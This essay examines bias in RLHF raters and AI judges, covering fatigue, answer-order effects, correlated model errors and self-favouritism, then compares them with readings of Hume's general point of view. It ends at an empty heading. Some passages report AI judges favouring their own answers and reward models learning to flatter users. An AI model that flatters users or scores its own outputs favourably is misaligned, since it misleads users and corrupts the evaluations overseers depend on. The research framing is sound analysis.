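The simplest remedy is to give raters more time. The reference answers in the story experiment came from people who had read the same stories without a time limit. Closer checking also helped in the study by Hosking and colleagues, who found factual errors that crowdworkers had missed. Experts can do more in the same time because they know where errors are likely to be.

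Tools help raters only to the extent that raters use them to check what matters. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run the code, but in a pilot they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, compared with about 34 in the benchmark's set. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to find. Better tests would have shown that the untrained model's program was closer to correct.

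Someone has to ask the colleague for their side of the quarrel, because neither an experienced mediator nor an extra hour would reveal it. If nobody does, raters can at least reward an answer that notes it is based on only one side, since they can tell that the colleague's account is missing without knowing what it would contain.

### Tired and distressed raters

Working conditions can produce a shared bias even if raters differ in taste and knowledge. Toward the end of a long shift, for example, many raters may become less willing to read a critical answer carefully. Their errors would look like separate lapses, but would all favour whichever answer is easier to approve.

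Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, provide a framework for studying this, with no data on whether it happens. They distinguish raters' lasting traits from their state while working, which includes mood and attention. Suppose raters normally prefer one answer with probability p₀, and a particular state changes that probability by δ. If a fraction f of the ratings come from people in that state, the pooled preference is:

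p₀ + fδ

Suppose raters are evenly split when rested, a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer. The pooled preference for that answer rises from 50% to 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions measures the 53% more precisely but doesn't return it to 50%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 53% preference for the supportive answer gives it a reward advantage of about 0.12. Training can enlarge this advantage. A model that initially gives the two answers equally often gives the supportive one about 62% of the time after training at an optimisation strength of 4.

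Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under psychological strain would prefer answers that offer immediate reassurance and postpone advice. Many raters work for the same few contractors, and some may move between rating answers and screening violent or abusive material. There is evidence of psychological strain among people who screen such material, but much less evidence about people who compare AI answers. The researchers propose checking whether raters' preferences drift during a shift or change after they have seen many distressing prompts. The most direct test would require rater identities and work histories, which companies rarely publish.

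Ghafouri and colleagues studied a related problem, raters who gave inconsistent answers, in two public datasets. They found that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and changed average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters had only added noise, removing them should have left the averages roughly unchanged.

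Fatigue is only one possible explanation for the result. Some raters may have had no opinion and answered because the task required it, and others may have responded to the wording of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey results can change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". A developer could offer raters that option, limit shift lengths and repeat some comparisons at different times of day. Removing inconsistent raters is riskier, because it may remove a group whose values differ from everyone else's.

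### Showing the answers in both orders

AI judges make it easier to separate a bias from an honest difference of opinion, because a developer can have the same judge assess the same answers many times, changing only one detail. The clearest example of such a detail is the order of the answers, which has nothing to do with their quality.

Suppose the critical answer is better by 0.3, but a judge adds 0.5 to whichever answer comes first. With the critical answer first, it wins by 0.8. With the supportive answer first, the critical one loses by 0.2. The average of the two results is 0.3, which is exactly right. If d is the real difference and k is the bonus for coming first:

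[(d + k) + (d − k)] / 2 = d

The judge doesn't have to recognize its bias or try to correct it. Averaging a thousand copies of the judge would not reduce the bias if the supportive answer came first for every copy.

The bias cancels fully only if coming first helps both answers equally. If coming first adds 0.7 to the supportive answer but 0.3 to the critical one, the average is 0.1 instead of 0.3. Developers also lose information when they record only which answer won. In the first example, the two verdicts conflict, so the usual rule would call the comparison a tie even though the critical answer is better.

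The order in which two answers appear can affect a large share of verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs and found that reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts in 25%, 44% and 76% of cases. Some of these inconsistencies may have been noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance.

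Other tests found much smaller effects. When Soumik gave five judges two identical answers, they chose the first at most 4 percentage points more often than the second. But a judge may find it easy to call identical answers a tie and still be influenced by order when the answers differ. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash in both orders raised its agreement with human preferences by 4.7 points.

Asking judges to be impartial is less dependable. In one of Kohli's tests, a standard prompt told nine judges to be impartial, and all nine still had some preference for the first answer. When Yin and colleagues named the bias in their instructions, the share of verdicts that stayed the same in both orders rose from 80% to 84% for one judge and from 84% to 86% for another, but fell from 87% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6.

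Order can matter even when a judge scores one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the position of each score in the list of options influenced six judges. It proposes rearranging the list so that each score appears equally often in every position.

Reversing the order works so well because it leaves the answers unchanged. A developer can often do something similar with formatting by removing it from both answers. Length and confidence are harder to correct for, because shortening an answer or making it more cautious may change what the user learns from it.

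### Different models with the same mistakes

A panel of different models may not remove the biases that remain after a developer has dealt with order bias. The earlier studies found that AI panels had far fewer effective votes than judges, and further work suggests that choosing models from different companies is not enough to fix this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

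Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer judges. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from about 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong often enough to outweigh this gain in independence, and the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of three leading models.

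Forecasts can be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, so the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation between people's errors is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. This comparison is loose because the human figure comes from other research and because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

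Kohli tried several ways to make his nine judges more independent. Rewording the prompt and adding randomness to the answers barely changed their correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased it, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72% to 69%. More elaborate voting methods didn't help much. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

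Shared errors also distort how a judge ranks other models. If the judge's own answer to a question is wrong, it marks other models right for giving the same answer and wrong for giving the correct one. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overestimated models less accurate than themselves and underestimated more accurate ones. A model trained on these verdicts could learn the judge's mistakes.

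### AI judges that favour their own answers

AI judges may also favour answers they wrote themselves, which resembles self-agreement bias in people. This is hard to measure because a good model may deserve the high scores it gives itself. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to separate favouritism from quality. They had nine models answer almost 600 prompts and score one another's answers, while three trained people rated each answer. The researchers then estimated how much higher a judge scored its own answers than other models' answers that people had rated equally good.

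GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of other models from the same company. Two older Claude models showed almost no favouritism, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The estimates depend on the human ratings being a fair measure of quality. If people and a judge both favour confident answers, for example, this method won't reveal that shared bias.

The favouritism doesn't seem to come simply from a judge being told that something is its own. When Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review earlier verdicts, describing them as its own rather than another model's changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Hiding which model wrote an answer may therefore do little good if the judge prefers a style it also writes in.

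A developer can avoid direct favouritism by using a judge from another company. With several such judges, opposing preferences for particular models may partly cancel. But judges about as capable as the model they assess may well make many of the same mistakes as it does, and some of those mistakes will look like good answers to all of them.

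## Hume's general point of view and its rival readings

In the book on morals in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume explained how people with partial feelings come to agree about character. He reworked the explanation in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) and followed it with an essay on taste in 1757. The three versions differ, which is one reason philosophers still disagree about what Hume thought makes a moral judgment correct.

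### The trouble with sympathy

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume says that a character trait is a virtue if contemplating it gives people a certain kind of pleasure, and a vice if contemplating it makes them uneasy. He means lasting traits such as generosity or indolence, and treats a single action only as a sign of the trait behind it. He thinks people approve of a trait because it is useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others.

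An observer who gains nothing from a stranger's generosity still takes pleasure in it. Hume explains this by sympathy, by which he means a process that passes any kind of feeling from one person to another. He compares people to strings wound to the same tension, where the movement of one sets off the rest. Hume says that even watching the attendants heat the irons before an operation would fill him with pity and terror. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, an observer who sees the signs of a feeling, or its usual cause, forms an idea of that feeling. If the other person is nearby or similar to the observer, the idea becomes more vivid, until the observer has the feeling too.

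People therefore sympathize more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with compatriots than with foreigners. Yet they approve equally of the same qualities in China and in England. Hume raises the objection himself that if sympathy varies while esteem stays the same, esteem can't come from sympathy.

Hume first replies that the objection would count equally against any theory that bases morals on feeling. Whatever the source of the pleasure, nobody takes as lively a pleasure in the virtues of an ancient Greek as in those of a close friend. He then argues that people allow for their position when they judge character, as they do when they judge what they see. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful. A diligent servant may inspire more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus, one of Julius Caesar's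 assassins, inspires in a reader of history. The master still doesn't call the servant more admirable, because he knows that he would feel more for Brutus if he had known him equally well.

### How people correct their feelings

The correction begins when observers set their own interest aside. People naturally resent a rival who opposes them out of self-interest. But Hume says people who remember that everyone is somewhat selfish will not blame the rival.

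Once observers have left their own position, Hume has them sympathise with the person they are judging and those who deal with that person. To judge whether a landlord is kind, for example, they consider how the landlord's temper affects the tenants, the family and the landlord. He argues that these are the only interests that look the same to every observer. Two observers who want different things for themselves can both consider what happens to the tenants.

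In a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume calls these people the "narrow circle" in which a person moves. He confines the general point of view to them because human generosity seldom extends beyond friends, family and country, and we shouldn't expect the impossible of anyone. The size of the circle depends on the person's role. In a note to the *Enquiry*, Hume says that people judge a statesman by the good or harm he does to his own country, without counting the damage to its rivals. He adds that mankind does better when everyone looks after their own community than when they pursue some vague good of the species.

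Observers must also allow for luck. A generous person in a dungeon helps nobody, so there are no grateful beneficiaries to sympathise with, but people still admire the prisoner's generosity. Hume writes that "virtue in rags is still virtue," and explains that people follow general rules about what a trait usually causes. Their imagination moves from the trait to its normal effect, even when they know that something has blocked it. A well-planned house similarly pleases them even if nobody will ever live in it. They feel more for a generous person whose gifts reach someone, but they don't call that person more virtuous, because the difference is only good fortune. Another note to the *Enquiry* gives the example of a peach tree that is no worse for having lost its fruit to snails.

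### When feelings do not follow

Hume doubted that the correction always reaches people's feelings. He says experience teaches them to correct their sentiments, or at least their language where the sentiments are "more stubborn". Someone who has lost a fair lawsuit may admit that the other side behaved honestly and still be unable to forgive them. People then say that reason requires them to be impartial but that they can't manage it. In Hume's theory, reason alone cannot oppose a passion, so what they call reason is a calm passion that comes from taking a more distant view.

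A calm passion may be too weak to change whom a person loves or hates, but people can still base their public judgments on it. Hume considers such judgments "sufficient for discourse" in company, in the pulpit, on the stage and in the schools. In the *Enquiry*, he compares distant virtue to a fixed star, which we know by reason may be as bright as the sun, although we don't feel its heat.

Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”*, rejects the usual reading, on which moral approval itself is stronger towards people nearby and observers adjust for this. Chamberlain argues that Hume's explanation of virtue in rags rules this reading out. If people automatically approve of any trait of a kind that usually does good, then benevolence in China and in England should produce equally strong approval from the start. Warmer feelings such as love and gratitude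 do vary with distance. On this reading, at least in the *Enquiry*, people take the common point of view simply by voicing their calm approval and leaving out the warmer feelings.

The comparison between the servant and Brutus supports Chamberlain, since the feelings Hume mentions there are love, kindness, affection and admiration. Other passages do not support Chamberlain's reading. Hume writes in the *Treatise* of correcting "the different sentiments of virtue", and in a note to the *Enquiry* he says that people correct inequalities in their feelings of "love and approbation". Chamberlain leaves open whether Hume held the usual view in the *Treatise*, and calls the wording of the note misleading. But this evidence is hard to dismiss, because the note is about exactly this kind of correction.

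### Why people need a common standpoint

Hume claims that without a common point of view, people could never agree in their judgments of character, or even converse on reasonable terms, because their pleasures and interests differ. Each person would also contradict their own earlier judgments when their relationships changed, such as when a stranger became a friend.

In the *Conclusion* of the *Enquiry*, Hume connects this with the meaning of moral words. A man who calls someone his enemy or rival expresses a feeling that comes from his own situation, and doesn't expect others to share it. If he calls the same person vicious or depraved, he expects his whole audience to agree, so he has to choose a point of view they can share. Hume thinks that only humanity, a concern for others that everyone has to some degree, makes this possible, because cruelty offends everyone's humanity, while different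 things satisfy different people's ambition.

Sympathy, like selfishness, can cause conflict. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, gives the example of two parents who clash because each sympathises with their own child. He also points out that people who merely report different feelings don't contradict each other. To do that, they need a shared standard, as they have for colours. People call a box red if it looks red to someone with normal sight in daylight, so they can say that a red box looks brown under a certain lamp.

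The need for agreement doesn't by itself show which standpoint people should adopt, since they could agree by judging everyone according to the interests of the king. Hume has a reason to prefer the interests of those around the person being judged, because any observer can sympathise with them. But his readers disagree about whether this reason makes the resulting judgments correct or only explains why people make them.

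### The ideal observer

On one influential reading, the correct judgment is the one an ideal observer would make, someone who knows all the relevant facts and has no bias. Sayre-McCord names John Rawls and Roderick Firth among the philosophers who have found this idea in Hume. The *Enquiry* gives this reading some support. Hume defines virtue there as whatever gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and he can hardly mean an ignorant or prejudiced spectator. He also says that people should know all the circumstances of a case before they blame or approve.

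Firth's own ideal observer is much more demanding than Hume's spectator or Adam Smith's similar impartial spectator. It knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Ben-Moshe reports in *Hume’s General Point of View* that Firth thought any plausible description of such an observer would partly describe God.

Sayre-McCord replies that Hume asks observers to consider how a trait usually affects the people around its owner, a standpoint that is neither fully informed nor equally sympathetic to everyone. Suppose a minister's zeal wins a fishing dispute, which brings the minister's country ten million pounds and costs its neighbour fifteen million. An ideal observer who counted everyone equally would see a net loss of five million, but Hume's observer would praise the zeal for serving the minister's country.

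Sayre-McCord also thinks the standpoint is better for not being ideal. Nobody can consult an ideal observer, so people would have to estimate its verdict. Since they already disagree about how someone's character affects everybody, their estimates would almost certainly disagree too. He concedes that this is debatable, because honest estimates might be close enough to settle most disputes. Ben-Moshe adds that people may have no reason to care what such a remote being would approve of.

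Anyone who thinks that pleasure and pain matter equally wherever they occur will object that the narrow circle leaves out the neighbour's fishermen, and will want a wider standard. Sayre-McCord answers on Hume's behalf that such a person has to explain why people should care about those for whom they feel neither sympathy nor anything else. But an observer could sympathise with foreign fishermen, since Hume says in the *Conclusion* that cruelty in any country or age arouses repugnance in those who hear of it. Hume therefore needs his other argument, that everyone does better when statesmen look after their own countries, which is a claim about consequences and could be false.

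### What a person's circle can get wrong

The narrow circle may also give a poor picture of the person at its centre. Ben-Moshe collects several such difficulties from earlier commentators. They arise, for example, with a surgeon who is gentle with patients, harsh with nurses and seldom at home.

Rachel Cohon and Annette Baier point out that people show different traits to different acquaintances. Observers who sympathise only with the surgeon's patients will never learn about the surgeon's harshness. Cohon adds that one trait can affect people differently, as when the surgeon's bluntness helps one trainee and crushes another. Jacqueline Taylor objects that the circle may be biased. If the surgeon and the people in the operating theatre all despise foreigners, those people may find the surgeon's contempt agreeable, and an observer who sympathises with them will approve of it.

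Hume introduced the circle because an observer's sympathy with the person varies with distance. Stephen Darwall objects that sympathy with the circle varies too. Someone who has worked with the nurses will feel more for them than someone who has only read about the hospital, so the two may judge the surgeon differently even if they know the same facts.

Hume has a partial answer to the first difficulty. He says that people consider someone in all their relations, for example as a companion, friend, master, husband and father. His "ultimate test" of virtue is whether there is any relation to that person in which one would not wish to stand. The surgeon fails the test as soon as the observer imagines being one of the nurses. But a single observer is unlikely to know enough about everyone's relations with the surgeon to apply the test properly.

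Ben-Moshe considers two repairs that other philosophers have discussed. In the first, an observer sees the surgeon through the eyes of idealised acquaintances, who are fair and well informed. But Hume never proposes this, and he wants observers to consider people in their actual surroundings. The second repair relies on reflection. Near the end of the *Treatise*, Hume says that people who examine their moral sense find that they approve of it, which might give them a reason to trust it. Ben-Moshe objects that Hume makes very little use of this idea, and that biased people may be just as biased when they reflect.

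### Explaining agreement without justifying it

The difficulties matter less if Hume never meant to show that moral judgments are correct. Cohon starts from two puzzles about Hume's theory. If people judge character by working out what they would feel in some other position, their judgments look like conclusions of reason about cause and effect, yet Hume insists that moral judgment depends on feeling. He also holds that feelings don't represent anything, so he can't say that feelings from the common point of view represent someone's character more accurately.

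Cohon's solution is that an observer who takes up this point of view has a real feeling there. This feeling may merge with the observer's first feeling or exist alongside it, so the loser of the lawsuit can both approve of an opponent and resent them. The observer also predicts how much love, hatred, pride or humility the opponent's character will produce. Unlike feelings, these predictions can be true or false. On Cohon's reading, people take up the common point of view to keep their predictions true and consistent, and so avoid serious practical trouble.

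Ben-Moshe also attributes to Cohon the view that Hume wanted to explain why people's moral judgments are so uniform, not what would justify them. The context in the *Treatise* supports this reading, since Hume introduces the correction to answer an objection about what causes esteem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise presents the correction as explaining why moral judgments are fairly uniform.

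Against this view, Ben-Moshe cites passages in which Hume distinguishes a right taste in morals from a wrong one and refers to a "rule of right". He adds that most moral theorists want to know whether their judgments are justified, but this is not evidence of what Hume was doing. The passages are better evidence but not decisive, because someone who explains a practice will also describe how people within it distinguish right from wrong. Sayre-McCord thinks that explaining moral judgments and justifying them can't be completely separated. He hopes that whatever explains people's moral views may also justify those views to the people who hold them.

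### A standpoint built in conversation

Taylor finds a different account in the *Enquiry*. As Ben-Moshe reports her reading, people build the common point of view together by talking and arguing, and draw on their own experience of character instead of relying on the reactions of one person's circle. Hume says there that much reasoning must often precede the right feeling, and that argument can correct a false taste. He also says that the more people converse, the more familiar they become with the general preferences on which they base praise and blame.

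A dialogue in the *Conclusion* illustrates how this might work. Hume imagines several people discussing a man named Cleanthes with his father-in-law. One praises Cleanthes for his honour and fair dealing, and a second for his hard work and knowledge of business. This surprises a third, who has met him only in lively company, where he was the wittiest person present. A fourth has seen him stay calm through serious misfortunes. Each knows only one side of Cleanthes, but together they describe a man of perfect virtue. Since everyone speaks well of him, the dialogue shows how people can pool what they know, but not how they might settle a disagreement.

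The strongest evidence for Taylor's reading is ambiguous. Hume says that exchanging sentiments in conversation "makes us form" a general standard. This could mean that people arrive at the standard by conversing, or that they need one before they can converse. Ben-Moshe illustrates the second meaning with someone whose desire for ice cream makes them go to an ice cream parlour as a means of satisfying it. Hume's sentence also appears in nearly the same form in the *Treatise*, so it can't by itself show that he changed his mind. He also didn't drop the narrow circle altogether, since the note about judging statesmen by their own countries comes from the *Enquiry*.

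It also matters whether agreement makes a judgment correct or only helps people find the correct one. If agreement alone made judgments correct, a community could turn cruelty into a virtue by approving of it. Hume knew that people catch bad passions from one another as easily as good ones, and in the *Conclusion* he mentions riots, factions and panics that start from trivial causes. Ben-Moshe therefore thinks a conversational account must specify who may take part and what the participants are trying to achieve.

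### True judges and their joint verdict

Hume came closest to answering these questions when he wrote about literature. *Of the Standard of Taste* begins with the common opinion that every taste is right, since a feeling doesn't refer to anything outside itself. But Hume observes that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton, and he concludes that some people judge better than others.

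Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When someone empties the barrel, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom, so each man had noticed something real that the other missed. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as sensitive if nobody had emptied the barrel, although it would have been harder to convince the others.

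A true judge needs five qualities. Hume describes what happens to critics who lack them.

| Quality | A critic who lacks it |
|---|---|
| Delicacy | Notices only the most obvious features |
| Practice | Judges with confusion and hesitation |
| Comparison | Admires trivial beauties that are closer to faults |
| Freedom from prejudice | Has distorted feelings about the work |
| Good sense | Misses the beauties of design and reasoning |

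Freedom from prejudice is the quality most like the general point of view. A critic who is the author's friend or enemy must set that relationship aside and judge "as a man in general". But the right standpoint also depends on the work. A critic reading a speech from another country must imagine being in the original audience and take its opinions and prejudices into account.

Few people have all five qualities, and Hume says that the "joint verdict" of those who do is the true standard of taste and beauty. He does not explain why the verdict has to be joint. If true judges were perfect, one would be enough, because they would all react the same way. Ben-Moshe argues that no single judge fully meets the conditions, so the standard comes from their agreement. But Hume never says that the judges have to discuss the work, and Ben-Moshe allows that other people might compare the judges' opinions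 instead.

Hume insists that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about as they do about other facts, even if true judges may be hard to tell from pretenders. Time also helps to separate good work from bad. Envy and fashion may raise a bad poet or hold back a good one for a while, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later.

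Even true judges will not agree on everything. Hume suggests that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that nobody is to blame for such differences. He is much less tolerant of moral differences. He can enjoy an old poem despite its outdated customs or false theories, but not if the poet presents vicious conduct without disapproval.

Philosophers disagree about how much of the essay carries over to moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* says that readers who concentrate only on the essay miss how closely Hume's aesthetics fits the rest of his philosophy. Hume often compares virtue with beauty, and Ben-Moshe uses this comparison to apply the joint verdict to morals. Chamberlain doubts that the analogy is close. On his reading, people share a moral standard because they automatically feel the same calm approval,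 so they don't need a critic's rare skills.

### Ben-Moshe's two stages

Ben-Moshe combines the narrow circle, the conversation and the joint verdict into one account. He presents this as a reconstruction that uses ideas from Hume's later work to solve the problems of the *Treatise*, and accepts that Hume never set it out himself.

In the first stage, each observer has to correct their own feelings by sympathising with at least some people in at least some of the social circles of the person being judged. The observer learns something about how that person's character affects others, and the observer's feelings become calmer and less partial. Anyone can do this, whereas few people could become true judges of art. But it only qualifies observers to help set the standard, because none of them is likely to know everything relevant or to lose every bias.

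In the second stage, the observers reason together. In the surgeon example, one observer has sympathised with the patients, another with the nurses and a third with the family. None of them could judge the surgeon's whole character alone. When they talk, the first learns about the surgeon's harshness and the second about the surgeon's patience. If the nurses resent the surgeon for reporting a theft, an observer who knows this can warn the others not to take all the nurses' complaints at face value.

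Conversation can also reveal the effects of distance. Suppose an observer who is friends with the nurses is much angrier than one who has the same information but lives in another town. By comparing their reactions, both can see that their position has affected their judgment, and they can ask how much of the difference comes from friendship. They can't learn from this comparison how much anger would be right, since the distant observer may feel too little.

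The observers aim to know fully and without bias how the surgeon's traits affect people in every circle, and to sympathize with those people without bias. The standard of virtue is what the observers would jointly approve of if they achieved this, so their actual agreement can be mistaken. If everyone asked at the hospital calls the surgeon a saint, but nobody has asked the nurses, the verdict is unreliable even if it is unanimous. Ben-Moshe regards this as a modest ideal observer theory. Unlike Firth's, it concerns a particular person's actual surroundings, and people can get closer to the ideal through ordinary conversation.

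He also explains why people should accept this ideal. People judge others by sympathising with those around them, and they find that these judgments go wrong when their information is incomplete or their sympathy is biased. They then try to learn more and correct the bias, and they would reach the ideal if they did this completely. He argues that because their first judgments consist of sympathetic feelings, the corrected feelings set the standard and are not merely evidence of some further moral fact. Critics may still ask whether people can recognise a bias in their sympathy without already relying on moral standards.

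One textual difficulty is that the shared reasoning in the *Enquiry* mostly concerns general standards, such as whether a kind of trait is a virtue, but Ben-Moshe applies it to the characters of particular people, as he acknowledges.

Ben-Moshe's claim that fully informed and unbiased observers would agree faces a more serious difficulty. They might know everything about the surgeon and still disagree about how much patience with patients makes up for harshness towards nurses. In the *Treatise*, Hume remarks that people naturally approve most of characters like their own, so a gentle person's idea of perfect virtue contains more benevolence and a bold person's more courage. Ben-Moshe could treat this as another bias in sympathy that observers must overcome. But Hume thought it almost impossible for critics to shed preferences that come from temperament, and he did not think they needed to.

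## How the two corrections compare with Hume's

Asking raters to be impartial has a clear counterpart in Hume, who wants observers to set aside their private situation before they praise or blame. Averaging raters has a counterpart only on some readings of Hume, and only if the raters have corrected themselves first. Hume never wrote about ratings, so this comparison relies on his texts and on experiments with raters, and someone who reads him differently could reject parts of it.

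Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but three works come close. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the developers' judgments to cases the developers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. These roles differ in why a rater's verdict counts, and Hume's interpreters disagree about much the same thing. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, discusses AI as an outside aid that could act as the spectator when people make decisions. *The Algorithmic Eye*, a forum essay, likens language models to Hume's true critics because the models' training text contains so many works and so much recorded admiration.

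### Sixty friends and forty enemies

A hundred wedding guests rate the character of a man who runs a bicycle repair shop, on a scale from −10 to +10. Sixty are his friends, who remember his favours and each give him 8. Forty are his enemies, including a rival he outbid for the shop's lease, and they each give him −7. The average is 2. If forty friends and sixty enemies had come instead, the average would have been −1, although his conduct was the same.

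Hume's judges would ask how the man's character affects the people who deal with him. They would find that he trains his apprentices patiently and charges customers fairly, but loses his temper with suppliers. Suppose his character deserves a rating of about 4, and the guests correct their feelings imperfectly, so his friends rate him 4.5 and his enemies 3.5.

| Guests | Average of uncorrected feelings | Average after correction |
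|---|---|---|
| 60 friends, 40 enemies | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 40 friends, 60 enemies | −1.0 | 3.9 |

The uncorrected average depends on who is invited. So does a majority vote, which would approve of the man at one wedding and condemn him at another. Inviting equal numbers of friends and enemies stops either side from dominating the average, but the resulting 0.5 only shows that the friends' warmth slightly exceeds the enemies' dislike, and gives no information about the apprentices.

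On Hume's account, the guests don't contradict one another, because a man can be one guest's enemy and another's friend. The average combines a hundred reports about the guests' relationships with the man rather than opinions of his character.

Averaging does capture some evidence of how the man treats people, since some guests do business with him. But a −7 from a supplier he has shouted at looks the same as a −7 from a rival he outbid. Hume's observer would take the supplier's complaint seriously and discount the rival's, since the man was only pursuing his own interest when he outbid him. A developer would need to know the reasons behind the scores to do the same.

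Hume's reason for leaving vanity out of his account of morals also applies to flattery. He says he excludes vanity because of its direction, not because it is weak. A vain person enjoys esteem from anyone, but only when it is for him. When a million users give a thumbs-up to answers that clear them of blame, they seem to share a taste, but each is pleased only on their own behalf. A user who likes a supportive answer about a quarrel with a colleague would be annoyed if the colleague got equally supportive advice. Cruelty, by contrast, offends people whoever the victim is. A reward model trained on the users' ratings can't distinguish these two kinds of agreement, and may learn flattery as if it were a common standard.

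### The case for averaging

Averaging doesn't require any rater to be impartial. If 4 is the right verdict on the shop owner, a developer who asks only an uncorrected friend is wrong by 4 points, and a developer who asks only an uncorrected enemy is wrong by 11. The average at the first wedding is wrong by only 2. This is a serious advantage if people can't correct themselves on request. In the death-penalty experiment, telling people to be unbiased did little or nothing, and Hume admits that the passions often don't follow the correction.

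Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) provide some theoretical support for both using many raters and improving each one. They replace the independence assumption of Condorcet's theorem with premises they consider easier to defend, and prove that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. They add that deliberation and education therefore matter, whereas both would seem unnecessary if a large enough crowd were always right.

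A more ambitious defence relies on economist John Harsanyi's theorem, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies as the usual technical argument for aggregating preferences. Roughly, if each person's preferences and the group's all follow the standard rules of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's preferences must be a weighted sum of the members'. But the theorem takes the members' preferences as given, so the verdict on the shop owner would still depend on who came to the wedding. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that even people who accept this ideal may often do better in practice with other rules.

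Hume gives other people's approval a supporting role. He says near the end of the *Enquiry* that when we care about our own character, we need to "prop our tottering judgment on the correspondent approbation of mankind". He is describing how people check their view of themselves, but a rater's view of a quarrel can be just as shaky. Comparing that view with other people's is useful after the rater has corrected it, when the remaining errors are smaller and less tied to friendship or enmity.

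### Which procedure each reading favours

Developers would collect ratings differently depending on which side they took in the dispute over what makes a corrected judgment right.

| Reading of Hume | What makes a verdict correct | Procedure it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | An informed and unbiased observer would give it | One well-instructed judge may be enough |
| Intersubjective | People who have corrected their partiality agree on it | Correction of each judge, then agreement |
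| Purely explanatory | The reading does not try to answer this | Neither |

On the ideal observer reading, a single judge with full information and no bias would be enough. Real judges fall short of this, so other raters help catch mistakes and, in Coyne's terms, provide evidence. The criticisms of Adam Smith's spectator that Tomczak lists apply equally to a single instructed judge. The spectator may share the biases of its society, there is no clear procedure for consulting it, and nobody can tell beforehand whether its advice is justified. Sayre-McCord expects people's estimates of an ideal observer's verdict to conflict, and a developer who uses only one judge would never see that conflict.

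The intersubjective reading requires making each judge impartial first and then averaging their judgments. If a developer averages the uncorrected ratings and then adjusts the result to remove flattery, it may be accurate, but no group of judges has agreed on it. Averaging corrected judgments doesn't guarantee agreement either. If 60 impartial judges prefer the critical answer about the quarrel and 40 prefer the supportive one, they have a majority but no joint verdict. The spectators who divided other people's earnings disagreed in this way. Hume accepted that good critics can blamelessly differ in some ways, so a developer who followed this reading might leave such a comparison out of the training data or record it as unsettled.

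This reading also differs from Coyne's model of authority, in which raters resemble a small legislature and get their authority partly from a random or representative selection process. Hume's judges qualify by correcting their feelings. Few people in a random sample of the public may have done this, and a panel limited to those who have may not represent the public. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's view that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries track the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. As a compromise, a developer could likewise pick raters at random, give them both sides of the quarrel and let them discuss it before voting.

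Ben-Moshe's two-stage account is close to this procedure but has a stricter standard. By that standard, even a unanimous verdict could be wrong if none of the raters had found out why the user missed the meetings.

A purely explanatory reading gives a developer no reason to prefer either correction, because explaining why people's judgments converge doesn't show that they should. It might still help predict what raters will do. If people adopt a common standpoint when they speak publicly, raters might agree more when asked an impersonal question than when asked about their personal feelings. In the hate speech experiment, the impersonal question didn't improve agreement until raters had detailed guidelines. This is weak evidence against the prediction, since applying a definition to a post is different from discussing someone's character in company.

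### Agreement by obedience

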